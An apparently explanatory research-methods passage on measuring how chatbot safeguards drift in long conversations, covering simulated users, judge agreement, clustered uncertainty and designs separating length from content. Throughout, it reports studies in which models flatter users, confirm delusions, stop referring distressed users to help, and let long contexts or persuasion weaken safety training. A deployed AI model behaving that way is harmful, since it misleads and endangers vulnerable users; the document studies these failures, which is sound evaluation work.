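Here s_A is A's final reply in a debate with its own copy, m_A is A's final reply in the debate with B, and the double bars denote distance. C averaged 23.6% over 17 pairs, ranging from −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash to 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Part of this convergence may be unrelated to habits, because m_A and m_B come from the same debate and may address the same point, while s_A and s_B come from two separate debates.

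To see which model moved more, Ko and Geiping calculated how far each had gone along the line towards its partner's region:

α_A = ⟨m_A − s_A, s_B − s_A⟩ / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

A value of 0 means the model did not move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved the whole distance. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27, so some models are much more easily influenced by their partners than others. Chance inflates these values. If A's debate with its own copy happened to end unusually far from B's region, almost any second debate would end nearer to that region, and the value would include the difference as if B had caused it.

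The ratings of specific habits matter more for simulated users. A judge found that models flattered more when their partner was Gemini Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. It also found that they commented more on the conversation itself when their partner was Claude Haiku, which does this more than the other models even when talking to a copy of itself. If researchers used a flattering model to simulate the user, the tested model might flatter more in response, and the researchers would record this as the tested model's own drift towards sycophancy. A seed prompt might suppress some of the simulator's habits, so the effect could be smaller in a user simulation than in a debate.

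Ko and Geiping also describe an extreme case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to little more than symbols. If one copy had been playing the user, the transcript might have been mistaken for a person and a chatbot drawing each other into mysticism.

This is a problem for tests with a single simulator. In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user in conversations with every tested model, including itself, and it had the safest score. It may well have been the safest model, but the design cannot rule out that it scored better because the simulated user was a copy of it. Shimgekar and colleagues found similar slopes for three tested models, but GPT-5-nano played all the users, so the simulator could have produced some of the shared trend. They acknowledge that two models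 may reinforce each other, and they describe their conversations as stress tests.

### The case for simulation

Despite these faults, simulation allows experiments that would be unethical with people. Shimgekar and colleagues could include the warning in one set of conversations and omit it from another without putting anyone at risk. Researchers can also give several models the same seed prompt, repeat each conversation as many times as their budget allows, and study combinations of illness and aim that are rare in donated logs. Developers can run such tests before they release a model.

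Unlike replay, simulation can also show whether a chatbot changes the user's mind. For example, a simulated card-game designer might stay in his job after good advice and so avoid a crisis. This advantage depends on the simulator reacting roughly as a person would, and the comparisons with real users have not tested that for emotional conversations. Differences between models tested with the same simulator are therefore more trustworthy than absolute rates, although a simulator can also affect some models more than others.

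### Checks on the simulator

Using more than one simulator is the simplest way to check whether a result depends on the simulator. In an invented example, a model's rate of flattery rises by 20 percentage points over a thread with one simulator and by 5 with another. Apart from chance, at least 15 points of the first rise then depend on the choice of simulator. Lu and colleagues found movement away from the assistant persona using three simulators, which makes it less likely that one simulator's habits caused it. Anthropic used two auditors in Petri 2.0, which serves a similar purpose.

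Researchers can also score the simulated user's messages by their position in the conversation, as Leins and colleagues did, to check whether the simulator stays in its role. If it drifts, they can remind it of the role. Leins and colleagues found no overall advantage in waiting for signs of drift before sending a reminder, so a fixed schedule may work as well. Researchers could also run a second set of conversations in which the same simulator plays an ordinary user, to measure how much the tested model changes when nobody brings up a delusion.

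The most demanding way to check a simulator is against real logs. Researchers could give it the first part of a logged conversation, have it write the user's next message, and compare many such messages with what the users really wrote. The comparison would be most informative where the chatbot had disagreed with the user, because the value of a live test depends on how the user responds to disagreement. Such disagreements may be scarce in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, where the chatbots usually affirmed or encouraged the user.

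## Scoring long conversations and counting the evidence

Whether a thread comes from a log, a replay or a simulator, someone has to turn its replies into numbers. Researchers start with a rubric, which describes each behavior and sets rules for what counts. Moore and colleagues, for example, define endorsing a delusion as expressing belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. They exclude fiction, jokes and common beliefs such as astrology. For each message, their judge first had to explain its decision and copy out the words that supported it. It then gave a score r from 0 to 10, where 5 meant a borderline case. A cut-off τ turns that score into a yes or a no:

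s = 1 if r ≥ τ, and s = 0 otherwise

Prevalence is the average of s over all the replies. A cut-off makes results easy to read but can distort measurements of drift. If a model's replies score 6 early in a thread and 7 late, a cut-off of 7 turns this one-point change into a jump in prevalence from 0% to 100%. A rise from 7 to 10 would not change prevalence.

Cut-offs also vary between studies. For the four codes about facilitating or discouraging harm, Moore and colleagues used a cut-off of 9 in the log study and 5 in DelusionEval. The lower cut-off includes more borderline replies, so the harm rates in the two studies are not comparable.

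Kirgis and colleagues instead added up the strength ratings, from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong), of every instance of a behavior in a reply. GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app averaged 0.78 per reply for sycophancy, which they describe as nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. But readers can't tell from such an average how often a behavior occurs or how serious it is, because one mild instance in 78% of replies would give the same average as one strong instance in 26%.

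### Scoring by reply or by thread

Researchers can score each reply or give the whole thread one score, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a study has 10 threads of 20 replies each, and 10 of the 200 replies are harmful. Then 5% of replies are harmful, but the share of threads with a harmful reply is 10% if all 10 are in one thread and 100% if each thread has one.

Some researchers count a thread as harmful if the judge flags any reply in it. This makes long threads look worse, because each additional reply is another one the judge could wrongly flag. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies would flag about 64% of harmless 20-reply threads at least once, if its mistakes were independent.

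Reading the whole thread can also reveal problems that no single reply shows. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, GPT-5 repeatedly urged the simulated user to seek help. The user eventually claimed to be calling a crisis line, then in an ambulance, then at the hospital, while still chatting. GPT-5 responded positively throughout. Each reply might earn credit for supporting the user, but a reader of the whole thread would notice that GPT-5 never questioned the story.

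### Agreement beyond chance

To find out how much a score depends on who gave it, researchers have several raters score the same replies. Raw agreement can be misleading. If a behavior is rare, two raters who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "yes" answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

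In the log study's check sample of 560 messages, the judge and the majority of three human raters agreed on 436, so p_o is 0.779. The judge flagged 299 messages and the human majority flagged 191, so p_e is 0.489. Kappa is therefore about 0.57 (the published value is 0.566). Agreement among the human raters was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because a majority of three people is usually more consistent than any one of them.

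Half of the messages in the check sample were random, and the researchers picked the other half because the judge had flagged them. Among the 280 random messages, the judge flagged 49 and the human majority flagged 25, but only 19 were flagged by both. The judge flagged the behaviors about twice as often as people did. Raw agreement was higher in the random half than in the whole sample, at 87.1%, but kappa was lower, at .448, because most random messages did not contain the behavior, which made chance agreement high.

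Agreement also varied widely between codes. Kappa was .898 for the chatbot's expressions of romantic interest but only .237 for claims that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance. For messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities, the paper gives .08 in the text and .25 in a table. With 20 messages per code, either figure could easily be off by 0.3.

For very rare behaviors, kappa can be undefined or very low even when raters mostly agree. The judge and the human majority agreed that none of 20 messages dismissed counterevidence, which makes kappa's numerator and denominator both zero. The three human raters were unanimous on 16 of the same 20 messages, yet their kappa was −.07.

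The human majority is not always right either. When Moore and colleagues reviewed the disagreements, they sometimes sided with the judge. In one case, all three raters had missed what may have been a summary of the user's question. In another, the judge had counted a plea to put down a knife as discouraging violence, although the message seemed to be about self-harm. Kappa measures only whether raters agree, so it can be high even when they share a misunderstanding.

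### Why the published figures are not comparable

Kirgis and colleagues report three statistics for the same pairs of human graders scoring the same replies. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their rank order. For kappa, they considered only whether each grader had marked the behavior, not its strength.

| Behavior | Pearson | Spearman | Kappa |
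|---|---|---|---|
| Help referral | .675 | .760 | .730 |
| Delusion reinforcement | .368 | .560 | .483 |
| Sycophancy | .208 | .237 | .195 |
| Harmful advice | .089 | .134 | .128 |
| All eight behaviors pooled | .413 | .461 | .415 |

For delusion reinforcement, the agreement looks weak or moderate depending on the statistic. Correlation also ignores consistent differences in the graders' severity. If one grader always gave twice the other's score, Pearson's correlation would be a perfect 1.

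Nicholls and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of .86 for their trained coders. This statistic estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than differences between coders. It rises when the replies vary more, and the study's sample included both very risky and very safe models. Some versions of the statistic describe the reliability of a single coder's scores, and others describe the reliability of several coders' average, which is higher. If single coders have a reliability of .75, the average of two has a reliability of about .86.

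The three figures (.566, .41 and .86) therefore don't show which team scored most accurately, because they are different statistics, calculated on different scales and mixtures of replies. Training probably helped Nicholls and colleagues' coders, and Kirgis and colleagues say that more training and fewer overlapping behaviors would have improved their agreement. Kirgis and colleagues' graders often marked the same passage under different labels, such as escalation and delusion reinforcement. When the team combined the eight behaviors into positive and negative groups, the correlation rose from .41 to .52.

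Low agreement on single replies does not necessarily undermine a comparison between models, because random disagreements partly cancel out in an average over many replies. Kirgis and colleagues' main results held whichever grader they used. Each human grader's scores also correlated better with the GPT-5 judge's (.51 and .50) than with the other human's. If all three made independent errors, the judge's scores were less noisy than either person's. But averaging does not remove a bias that affects one model, or one part of a thread, more than another.

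### Judge errors that look like drift

Two rates describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of replies with a behavior that the judge flags. Specificity, Sp, is the share of replies without it that the judge leaves unflagged. If the true prevalence is π, the measured prevalence is

m = π · Se + (1 − π) · (1 − Sp)

Suppose that 5% of a model's replies endorse a delusion at every point in a thread, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 80%. If the judge's specificity is 95% early in the thread, the measured rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%. If specificity later falls to 90%, the measured rate becomes 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 13.5%, an increase of more than half, although the tested model has not changed.

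A judge's accuracy could plausibly fall in this way. Judges are language models too, so context rot can affect them. The content also changes as a conversation develops, and after 200 messages about a delusion, a judge may attribute the user's belief to the chatbot or read a neutral reply as endorsing it.

A constant error rate, by contrast, makes real drift look smaller. The measured change in prevalence equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, a real rise of 20 percentage points would appear as a rise of 15.

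Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true prevalence:

π = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This correction works only if researchers know the error rates for the part of the thread they are correcting. If they applied the 95% specificity from early in the thread to the 13.5% rate measured late in it, they would get an estimate of 11.3%, more than double the true rate.

The risk is greatest when the judge reads as much of the thread as the tested model does. In DelusionEval, the judge received all the messages before the reply. It seems to have received them all even when Moore and colleagues added hundreds of earlier messages, because across all runs with GPT-5.4 at the default setting, the judge read 476 million tokens and GPT-5.4 read 452 million. Moore and colleagues report the judge's overall agreement with people, but not its agreement at each length of history. The paper's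 overall kappa of .566 is also for a different judge, the Gemini model used in the log study. GPT-5.1, which judged DelusionEval, had a kappa of .509 on the 16 codes in that test.

Judge error alone probably does not explain the whole rise in delusion-linked behavior. At the estimated 4 points per 100 added messages, the rise is about 14 points over 350 messages. If GPT-5.4's behavior did not change, the judge's specificity would have to fall by at least 14 points to produce that rise. Judge error could more easily explain the drop in the share of replies discouraging self-harm, from 70.0% to 58.9%. A judge that caught every such reply in the short histories but missed about one in six in the long ones would produce the whole drop.

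The log study's judge read at most four messages at a time, however long the thread, so it may have missed important earlier context. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Four messages from the middle of such a thread may not show whether the user is still writing a story.

Human graders can also create apparent drift. Kirgis and colleagues' research assistants pasted messages into the ChatGPT app by hand and graded each reply as it arrived. They knew which model they were grading and how far the conversation had gone, so their expectations could have influenced the scores. Giving graders short passages in random order, without the model's name, prevents this bias.

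Researchers can directly test whether the amount of context affects the judge by having it score the same replies several times, with different amounts of the earlier thread. Since the replies stay the same, any systematic change in the scores must come from the judge. The change might make the scores more accurate, because some replies make sense only in context, so people would also need to label a sample of replies from each part of the threads. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 95% to 90%, researchers would need about 430 early replies and 430 late replies that don't show the behavior. The log study's check sample had 20 messages per code.

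For rare and serious behaviors, people can read every message the judge flags. When Moore and colleagues did this, they rejected 12 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 51 of the 133 flagged for violent ones. This review removes false alarms but cannot find messages the judge missed.

### Replies from the same thread

Replies in the same conversation are not independent evidence, even if every reply is scored correctly, because they share a user, a topic and a history. If one reply endorses a delusion, the others in that conversation are more likely to do so.

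Let σ² be the variance of a single reply's score, n the number of replies in a thread and ρ the average correlation between two replies from the same thread. The variance of the thread's average is

(σ² / n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the replies were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ²/n. Because the replies resemble each other, the variance is larger by the factor in square brackets, called the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of replies divided by the design effect.

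Kirgis and colleagues' audit had 56 threads with 20 replies each, or 1,120 replies. If the correlation within a thread were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 1,120 replies would provide as much information as about 167 independent ones. If a behavior appeared in 30% of replies, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points instead of 2.7. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 threads, whose 280 replies would be equivalent to about 42 independent ones.

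Longer threads do little to improve such an average. In the same illustration, doubling the length of every thread to 40 exchanges would raise the effective sample size only from 167 to 176. Doubling the number of threads instead would add just as many replies but raise the effective sample size to 334.

The correlation helps, however, when researchers compare early and late replies within the same threads. Anything that makes a whole thread worse affects both replies, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. With 14 threads and a true rate of 30% at both positions, a correlation of 0.3 lowers the standard error of the difference from about 17 percentage points to about 14.5. Studies of drift therefore still need many threads, but they can get a more precise estimate from the same number by comparing early and late replies within each thread.

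### Resampling by thread and by participant

The simplest way to allow for this correlation is to average the replies in each thread first and then treat each average as one observation. Kirgis and colleagues did so, using

SE = (standard deviation of the thread averages) / √C

where C is the number of threads. They then multiplied the standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. That multiplier suits large samples, and for 14 threads it should be about 2.16. With that change, the interval for GPT-4o's help referrals in the app widens from about 0.1–1.5 to 0.0–1.6.

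For more complicated measures, researchers can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. To resample by thread, a program draws as many threads as the study had, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every reply in each drawn thread and recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Drawing single replies instead would break up the threads and make the interval too narrow.

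Resampling by thread is still not enough if several threads come from the same person. The log study has well over 100,000 chatbot messages, and if they were independent, the margin of error for the average rate of endorsing delusions (29.4%) would be less than 0.3 percentage points. But the messages come from only 19 people. If people's individual rates typically differed from the average by 15 points, an invented but plausible figure, the margin would be about 7 points.

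For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues therefore resampled at two levels:

1. They drew participants with replacement.
2. Within each chosen participant, they drew conversations with replacement.
3. They recalculated the difference between two models and repeated the process to obtain an interval.

This matters most for the harm codes, which depend on very few people. GPT-4o facilitated harm 6.2 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4 on excerpts from eight people, with an interval from 0 to 15.2. When the researchers left out one person at a time, the difference stayed between 3.8 and 7.4. This shows that no single person accounts for the result, but it can give a false sense of precision because it doesn't test how the result would change with a largely different group of people.

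In regressions, researchers often use clustered standard errors, which add up the errors within each person's data before estimating the uncertainty. Moore and colleagues used them when studying romance and thread length. The method works best with many people who contribute similar amounts of data, but one of their 19 participants contributed 31% of the messages. A common measure of effective sample size for unequal groups is 1 divided by the sum of the groups' squared shares. By this measure, their pooled messages are equivalent to data from about six or seven participants who each contributed the same number of messages.

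Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow when a study has few participants. With six people who contribute equally and whose results vary roughly normally, the interval is about 30% narrower than it should be. GPT-5.4's estimated advantage over GPT-4o in discouraging harm, which is based on six people, is 41.4 percentage points, with an interval from 25.1 to 54.1. Widening the interval to correct for the small sample would move the lower limit to about 18, which is still above zero.

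## Telling the effect of length from the effect of content

When OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, it explained that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. Since the parameters stay fixed, any such change must come from the context, and a long thread differs from a short one in more than its length. If the card-game designer gets a reckless answer at exchange 100, any of four things may have contributed:

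- Sheer length: a model may apply its safety training less reliably when its context holds a lot of other text, whatever that text is about.
- Subject matter: a man's hopes for his invention may draw encouragement at any length, and people may discuss such hopes in longer threads than they would a spreadsheet.
- The model's own earlier replies: it has already called the game a hit and helped to plan the print run.
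- What the user has revealed or pressed for: by exchange 100 he has described how much he hates his job and has asked for support several times.

These causes call for different remedies. Deleting old messages would help if length itself were the cause, but it might also delete the man's only mention of his savings. The update that OpenAI announced in May 2026 looks for subtle or evolving signs of risk across a conversation, so it addresses what users reveal, not length. OpenAI had earlier claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in "longer, more challenging conversations" (as The Decoder reported it), a figure that combines length and difficulty.

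### A design for each cause

To isolate one cause, researchers change it and hold the others as steady as they can:

| Possible cause | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sheer length | The amount of unrelated text before the test message | The test message and everything relevant to it |
| Subject matter | The topic of the thread | The number of messages and the seriousness of the user's situation |
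| The model's own earlier replies | The replies, which neutral text of equal length replaces | The user's messages |
| What the user has revealed or pressed for | The personal details in the thread, or how often the user pushes | The length of the thread and the test message |

Two causes may also strengthen each other, which researchers can detect only by varying both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model breaks a safety rule at these rates in neutral threads and in charged ones, where the user is in crisis or holds a delusion:

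| | Short thread | Long thread | Added by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4% | 6% | 2 points |
| Charged | 20% | 34% | 14 points |

With L = 1 for a long thread and C = 1 for a charged one (and 0 otherwise), the rate in percent is

y = 4 + 2L + 16C + 12LC

The last term, called the interaction, is the extra effect of length in charged threads. The average effect of length is 8 points, which matches the effect in neither kind of thread. Length multiplies the rate by 1.5 in neutral threads and by 1.7 in charged ones, so a researcher who reported only ratios would see two similar effects. The difference in points is more useful for estimating how many extra bad replies users will receive.

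Comparing short and long threads without accounting for their subject can badly misstate the effect of length. If 10% of short threads and 50% of long ones are charged, the overall rates are 5.6% and 20%, a rise of 14.4 points. If the share of charged threads had stayed at 10%, the rise would have been only 3.2 points.

Long charged threads contain more charged messages as well as more text, so researchers can't tell from even the complete table which of these raises the rate. They could help separate the two by adding a fifth group, made up of short charged threads extended with neutral messages until they are as long as the long ones. If the rate in this group stayed at 20%, the extra 14 points in the long charged threads would come from the additional charged messages. With one scored reply per thread, researchers would need about 260 threads in each of the four original groups for an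 80% chance of detecting the 12-point interaction.

### Adding text that has nothing to do with the question

One way to try to isolate the effect of length is to pad the prompt with whitespace, which contains nothing to distract a model. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that inserting 30,000 blank tokens lowered accuracy by up to 17% for a small Mistral model and 20% for a small Llama model. Larger models gave mixed results. On one task, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had perfect scores at every length, and Gemini improved by 8.6% on a set of mathematics problems.

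Filling a conversation with whitespace probably exaggerates the effect of length, because long runs of blanks are unlike the text models are trained on. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 59.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly with no added text. At a length of 4,096 tokens, it answered 57.5% correctly with ordinary neutral filler but only 36.0% with whitespace. The paper also tests masking, in which software hides the filler from the model but leaves a gap in the numbering of the tokens. In a retrieval task at 32,000 tokens, hidden filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while the same filler did not lower it when visible. Masking therefore probably exaggerates the effect of length too, since it also gives models unfamiliar input. These tests measure accuracy, mostly in small models, so they do not show whether ordinary filler would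 weaken a safeguard.

Huang and colleagues shortened the context in real conversations. Replies largely kept their quality when the model received only the latest exchange, or one-sentence summaries of its own earlier replies, with about an eighth of the usual context. If length alone did great damage in everyday conversations, shortening the context should have clearly improved the replies, unless the loss of useful information cancelled out the gain.

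*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) compared requests made alone with the same kinds of request made within longer conversations on mixed topics. In one task, the user asked for answers of at most five sentences, talked about other things, and then asked a question that invited a long answer. GPT-4o kept to the limit 96% of the time when the rule and the question were given together, but 63% when other conversation came between them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell less, from 96% to 89%.

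Myung concludes that length alone is not a dominant factor in these failures. The evidence from the five-sentence task is weak, because the 96% peak at ten turns that the paper cites comes from its table for a different task. Accuracy on the five-sentence rule averaged 35% at the three shortest lengths in the table (5 to 7 turns) and 23% at the three longest (8, 9 and 11). The evidence is stronger for the other task, in which models had to choose the right tool for each request. Accuracy there showed no steady trend between 6 and 15 turns, but it fell from 98% in conversations involving two tools to 64% in those involving five.

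### One instruction, whole or in pieces

Models can do worse even in short conversations. Laban and Hayashi took 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents, and gave models three versions of each. The whole version was the original instruction. The split version released the same information over several messages, and the model replied after each one. In one example, the user asks how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds in separate messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and some of them melt. The concatenated version put all the split pieces in a single message, to check whether the rewording had lost anything.

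Models scored 95.1% as well on the concatenated version as on the whole one, so rewording explains little of the 39% average drop on the split version. The paper also describes this drop as a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative loss of 28%, whereas the 39% figure averages the percentage losses across models and tasks. The scoring favored the split version, since a conversation ended in success as soon as any attempt was correct.

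Each model attempted every instruction ten times in each form. Laban and Hayashi defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When they split the instructions, aptitude fell by 16% but unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still solve most of the tasks in their best runs, but their runs went wrong more often. Unreliability in split conversations stayed at around 30 points even when both the tested model and the simulated user ran at temperature 0.

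Length alone explains these results poorly. In an additional test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received 31 instructions, each split into one to eight pieces. The drop already appeared with two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference.

Another test shows how much the earlier exchanges lower scores. At the end of a split conversation, the simulated user repeated all the information in one message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when it received the concatenated message with no conversation before it. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 50.4% to 66.5%, compared with 84.4% for the concatenated message alone. The final message contained everything the models needed, so the shortfall of 14 to 18 points comes from what preceded it.

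Newer models have the same weakness. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 627 instructions and found these losses, on a scale of 100 points:

| Model | Loss when the instruction came in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

The two newest models lost the least, but the repeat was also a milder test, so comparing their losses with the 2025 figures would overstate the progress. GPT-4o, which appears in both studies, lost an average of about 28 points across the six tasks in the original.

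### Replacing the model's own replies

When Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", average scores rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.1), only about a seventh of the average loss in the table.

This small average combines large effects in both directions. Without their own earlier replies, models scored 22.3 points higher on tasks that required calls to other software and 13.3 points lower on programming tasks, where those replies may have contained usable code. DeepSeek did 14.9 points worse without its replies, while the other four models did better.

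Replacing a reply with one word also shortens the conversation history. In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues therefore repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points with the long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones. It evidently came from removing the content of the replies rather than from shortening the history, at least in conversations this short.

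*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the drop reflects a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, not a loss of ability. The small fall in aptitude supports this account, which also fits the finding that models often answer before they have all the facts. It would also explain why deleting the premature answers recovers only part of the loss.

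Researchers could apply the same method to safeguards. They could put everything the card-game designer says about his savings, job and plans into one message. If the model warned him then, but not when the same facts arrived over 20 exchanges, the cause would have to be the way the facts arrived, the replies between them or the added length, because the subject and the facts would be the same in both cases.

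### The same distress with and without a delusion

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) kept every conversation to 16 turns (apparently exchanges) and varied whether the user held a delusion. They created 30 simulated users from features of 40 reported cases and ran each user in two versions. Both versions began with the same calm opening, became more distressed on the same schedule, and ended with thoughts of self-harm or of harming others, but only one also held a delusion. The whole study, including tests of several protective prompts, has 4,200 conversations with six models.

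Smaller models pointed users towards help much less often when a delusion was present. In the last four turns, when the danger was greatest, OLMo-3-7B did so at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B instead pointed users towards help more often when a delusion was present.

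The two groups also differed in how often they confirmed delusions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in fewer than 5% of turns with deluded users, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and the three smaller models in 53–61%. All six stayed below 6% with the other users, but those users expressed no delusions to confirm. How often the models pointed users to help is a fairer comparison because both versions of the user needed help.

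When Aquilina and colleagues instructed the models to rate the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the last four turns, whether or not the user had a delusion. A failure to detect distress therefore does not explain why the models didn't offer help. Rating distress first reduced harmful replies to users without delusions but barely reduced them for users with delusions. The models confirmed delusions less often only when the researchers made them check for a delusion and plan a response to it.

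The study gives strong evidence for an effect of subject matter, but it cannot measure the effect of length. The users' distress rose on a schedule, so a change between turn 4 and turn 16 could be due to the number of turns or the worsening distress. Aquilina and colleagues varied how quickly distress rose, for instance by keeping users in mild distress for eight turns instead of four, and found no clear effect on the average results.

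Aquilina and colleagues also suggest that a model can accept so many premises that it can hardly object. Longer runs of accepted premises correlated with fewer offers of help in delusional conversations (−0.44) and slightly more in the others (+0.26). The model's own earlier replies could plausibly have this effect, but the correlation may also arise because models that tend to accept premises rarely suggest help. The simulated users reacted to each reply, so the conversations diverged after the opening. Aquilina and colleagues note that replaying frozen histories would give a cleaner test of their protective prompts, and it would also give a cleaner test of whether accepted premises make it harder for a model to object.

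### Users' own histories and unrelated conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared real conversation histories with unrelated text of the same length. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens per student. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint at any wrongdoing.

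The models gave this advice with no history, with a student's own history, with a memory profile that summarized that history, or with unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks. The table shows the sycophancy rate without any history and the change in percentage points with each kind:

| Model | No history | Unrelated conversations | Student's own history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
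| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

Claude Sonnet 4 rose by 2 points with the student's own history and by 33 with the profile, while GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either.

The unrelated conversations contained no information about the student, yet they raised sycophancy in GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini almost as much as the real histories did. This is the best evidence here that added length can affect how a model treats a user. It isn't conclusive, because the unrelated conversations also contained many replies in which a chatbot did what a user asked. A model could imitate that compliance, in which case length would have little to do with the result. Using filler without chatbot replies, such as encyclopedia articles, would separate the effect of length from the effect of compliant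 replies.

In three of the five models, a condensed profile of the user had a far larger effect than the full history, which is evidence against length as the cause. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, though, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the user's details.

Some of these figures are fragile. The regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so the changes in the table strictly describe only the eight participants who were neither, although the study found no significant differences between the groups. Llama also produced gibberish when given 55% of the unrelated histories and 38% of the real ones. Jain and colleagues excluded those cases, so Llama's +15 and +25 come from unmatched sets of histories.

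The information users revealed had a clearer effect on political answers. Students rated how closely explanations of policy matched their own views. On average, having a history made no significant difference for either of the two models in this test. But the match improved when a model could infer the student's politics from the history. When the inference was very accurate, ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when the model could infer nothing.

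### Pressing and reading

Users can also push a model towards a view. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, let them debate or read, and then asked it again. "Belief" here means only the answer a model gives. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When the other model instead tried to persuade GPT-5 by offering information, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers.

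These percentages do not describe typical questions, because the researchers picked safety requests that one model accepted and another refused. In the debates, each model also had to defend an assigned side, so its own arguments may have influenced its later answer. An assigned side is not necessary for a large change, though, because one also occurred with one-sided persuasion.

Between two and ten rounds of persuasion, changes in the models' stated answers appeared early and then leveled off, while changes in the actions they chose continued to grow. Pressure can therefore have much of its effect in a short conversation. People can also deliberately use long contexts to get around a model's safety training.

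Reading produced smaller changes. After long political texts, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of survey questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. With conservative texts, the changes increased as the reading grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but with progressive texts they usually came early or not at all. The models mostly started with progressive answers, which left more room to move in the conservative direction. Neither pattern shows the effect of length alone, because longer texts also contain more argument and the study did not include unrelated reading of equal length for comparison.

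Geng and colleagues tried to find out which sentences caused the changes in position by masking up to 200 that were closest in meaning to each survey question. The changes did not consistently shrink, and they conclude that the broader framing of a text matters more than specific information. Their samples are small for this purpose. Each figure covers about 30 combinations of text and question, so one changed answer moves it by more than 3 percentage points. With conservative texts, Grok changed position in 90% of cases when those 200 sentences were hidden, and also in 90% when it read only those sentences.

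### Where the results conflict

The evidence that length alone affects responses comes mainly from tests that added whitespace and from Jain and colleagues' tests with unrelated conversations. Li and colleagues found no effect of length when they padded neutral replies, and ordinary filler did little harm in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. These results could all be correct, because Li's conversations were far shorter than the students' histories. Li's tasks also had checkable answers, whereas personal advice leaves a model free to agree or object.

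The evidence for content comes from tests closer to the safeguards in question. Aquilina and colleagues changed how often models offered help without changing the length of the conversation, and the models in the Assistant Axis study drifted in therapy-like conversations but not in coding. Nicholls and colleagues found that the same history made some models riskier and others safer. Length alone could explain this only if it harmed some models and helped others, whereas models could easily differ in how they respond to signs that a user is ill.

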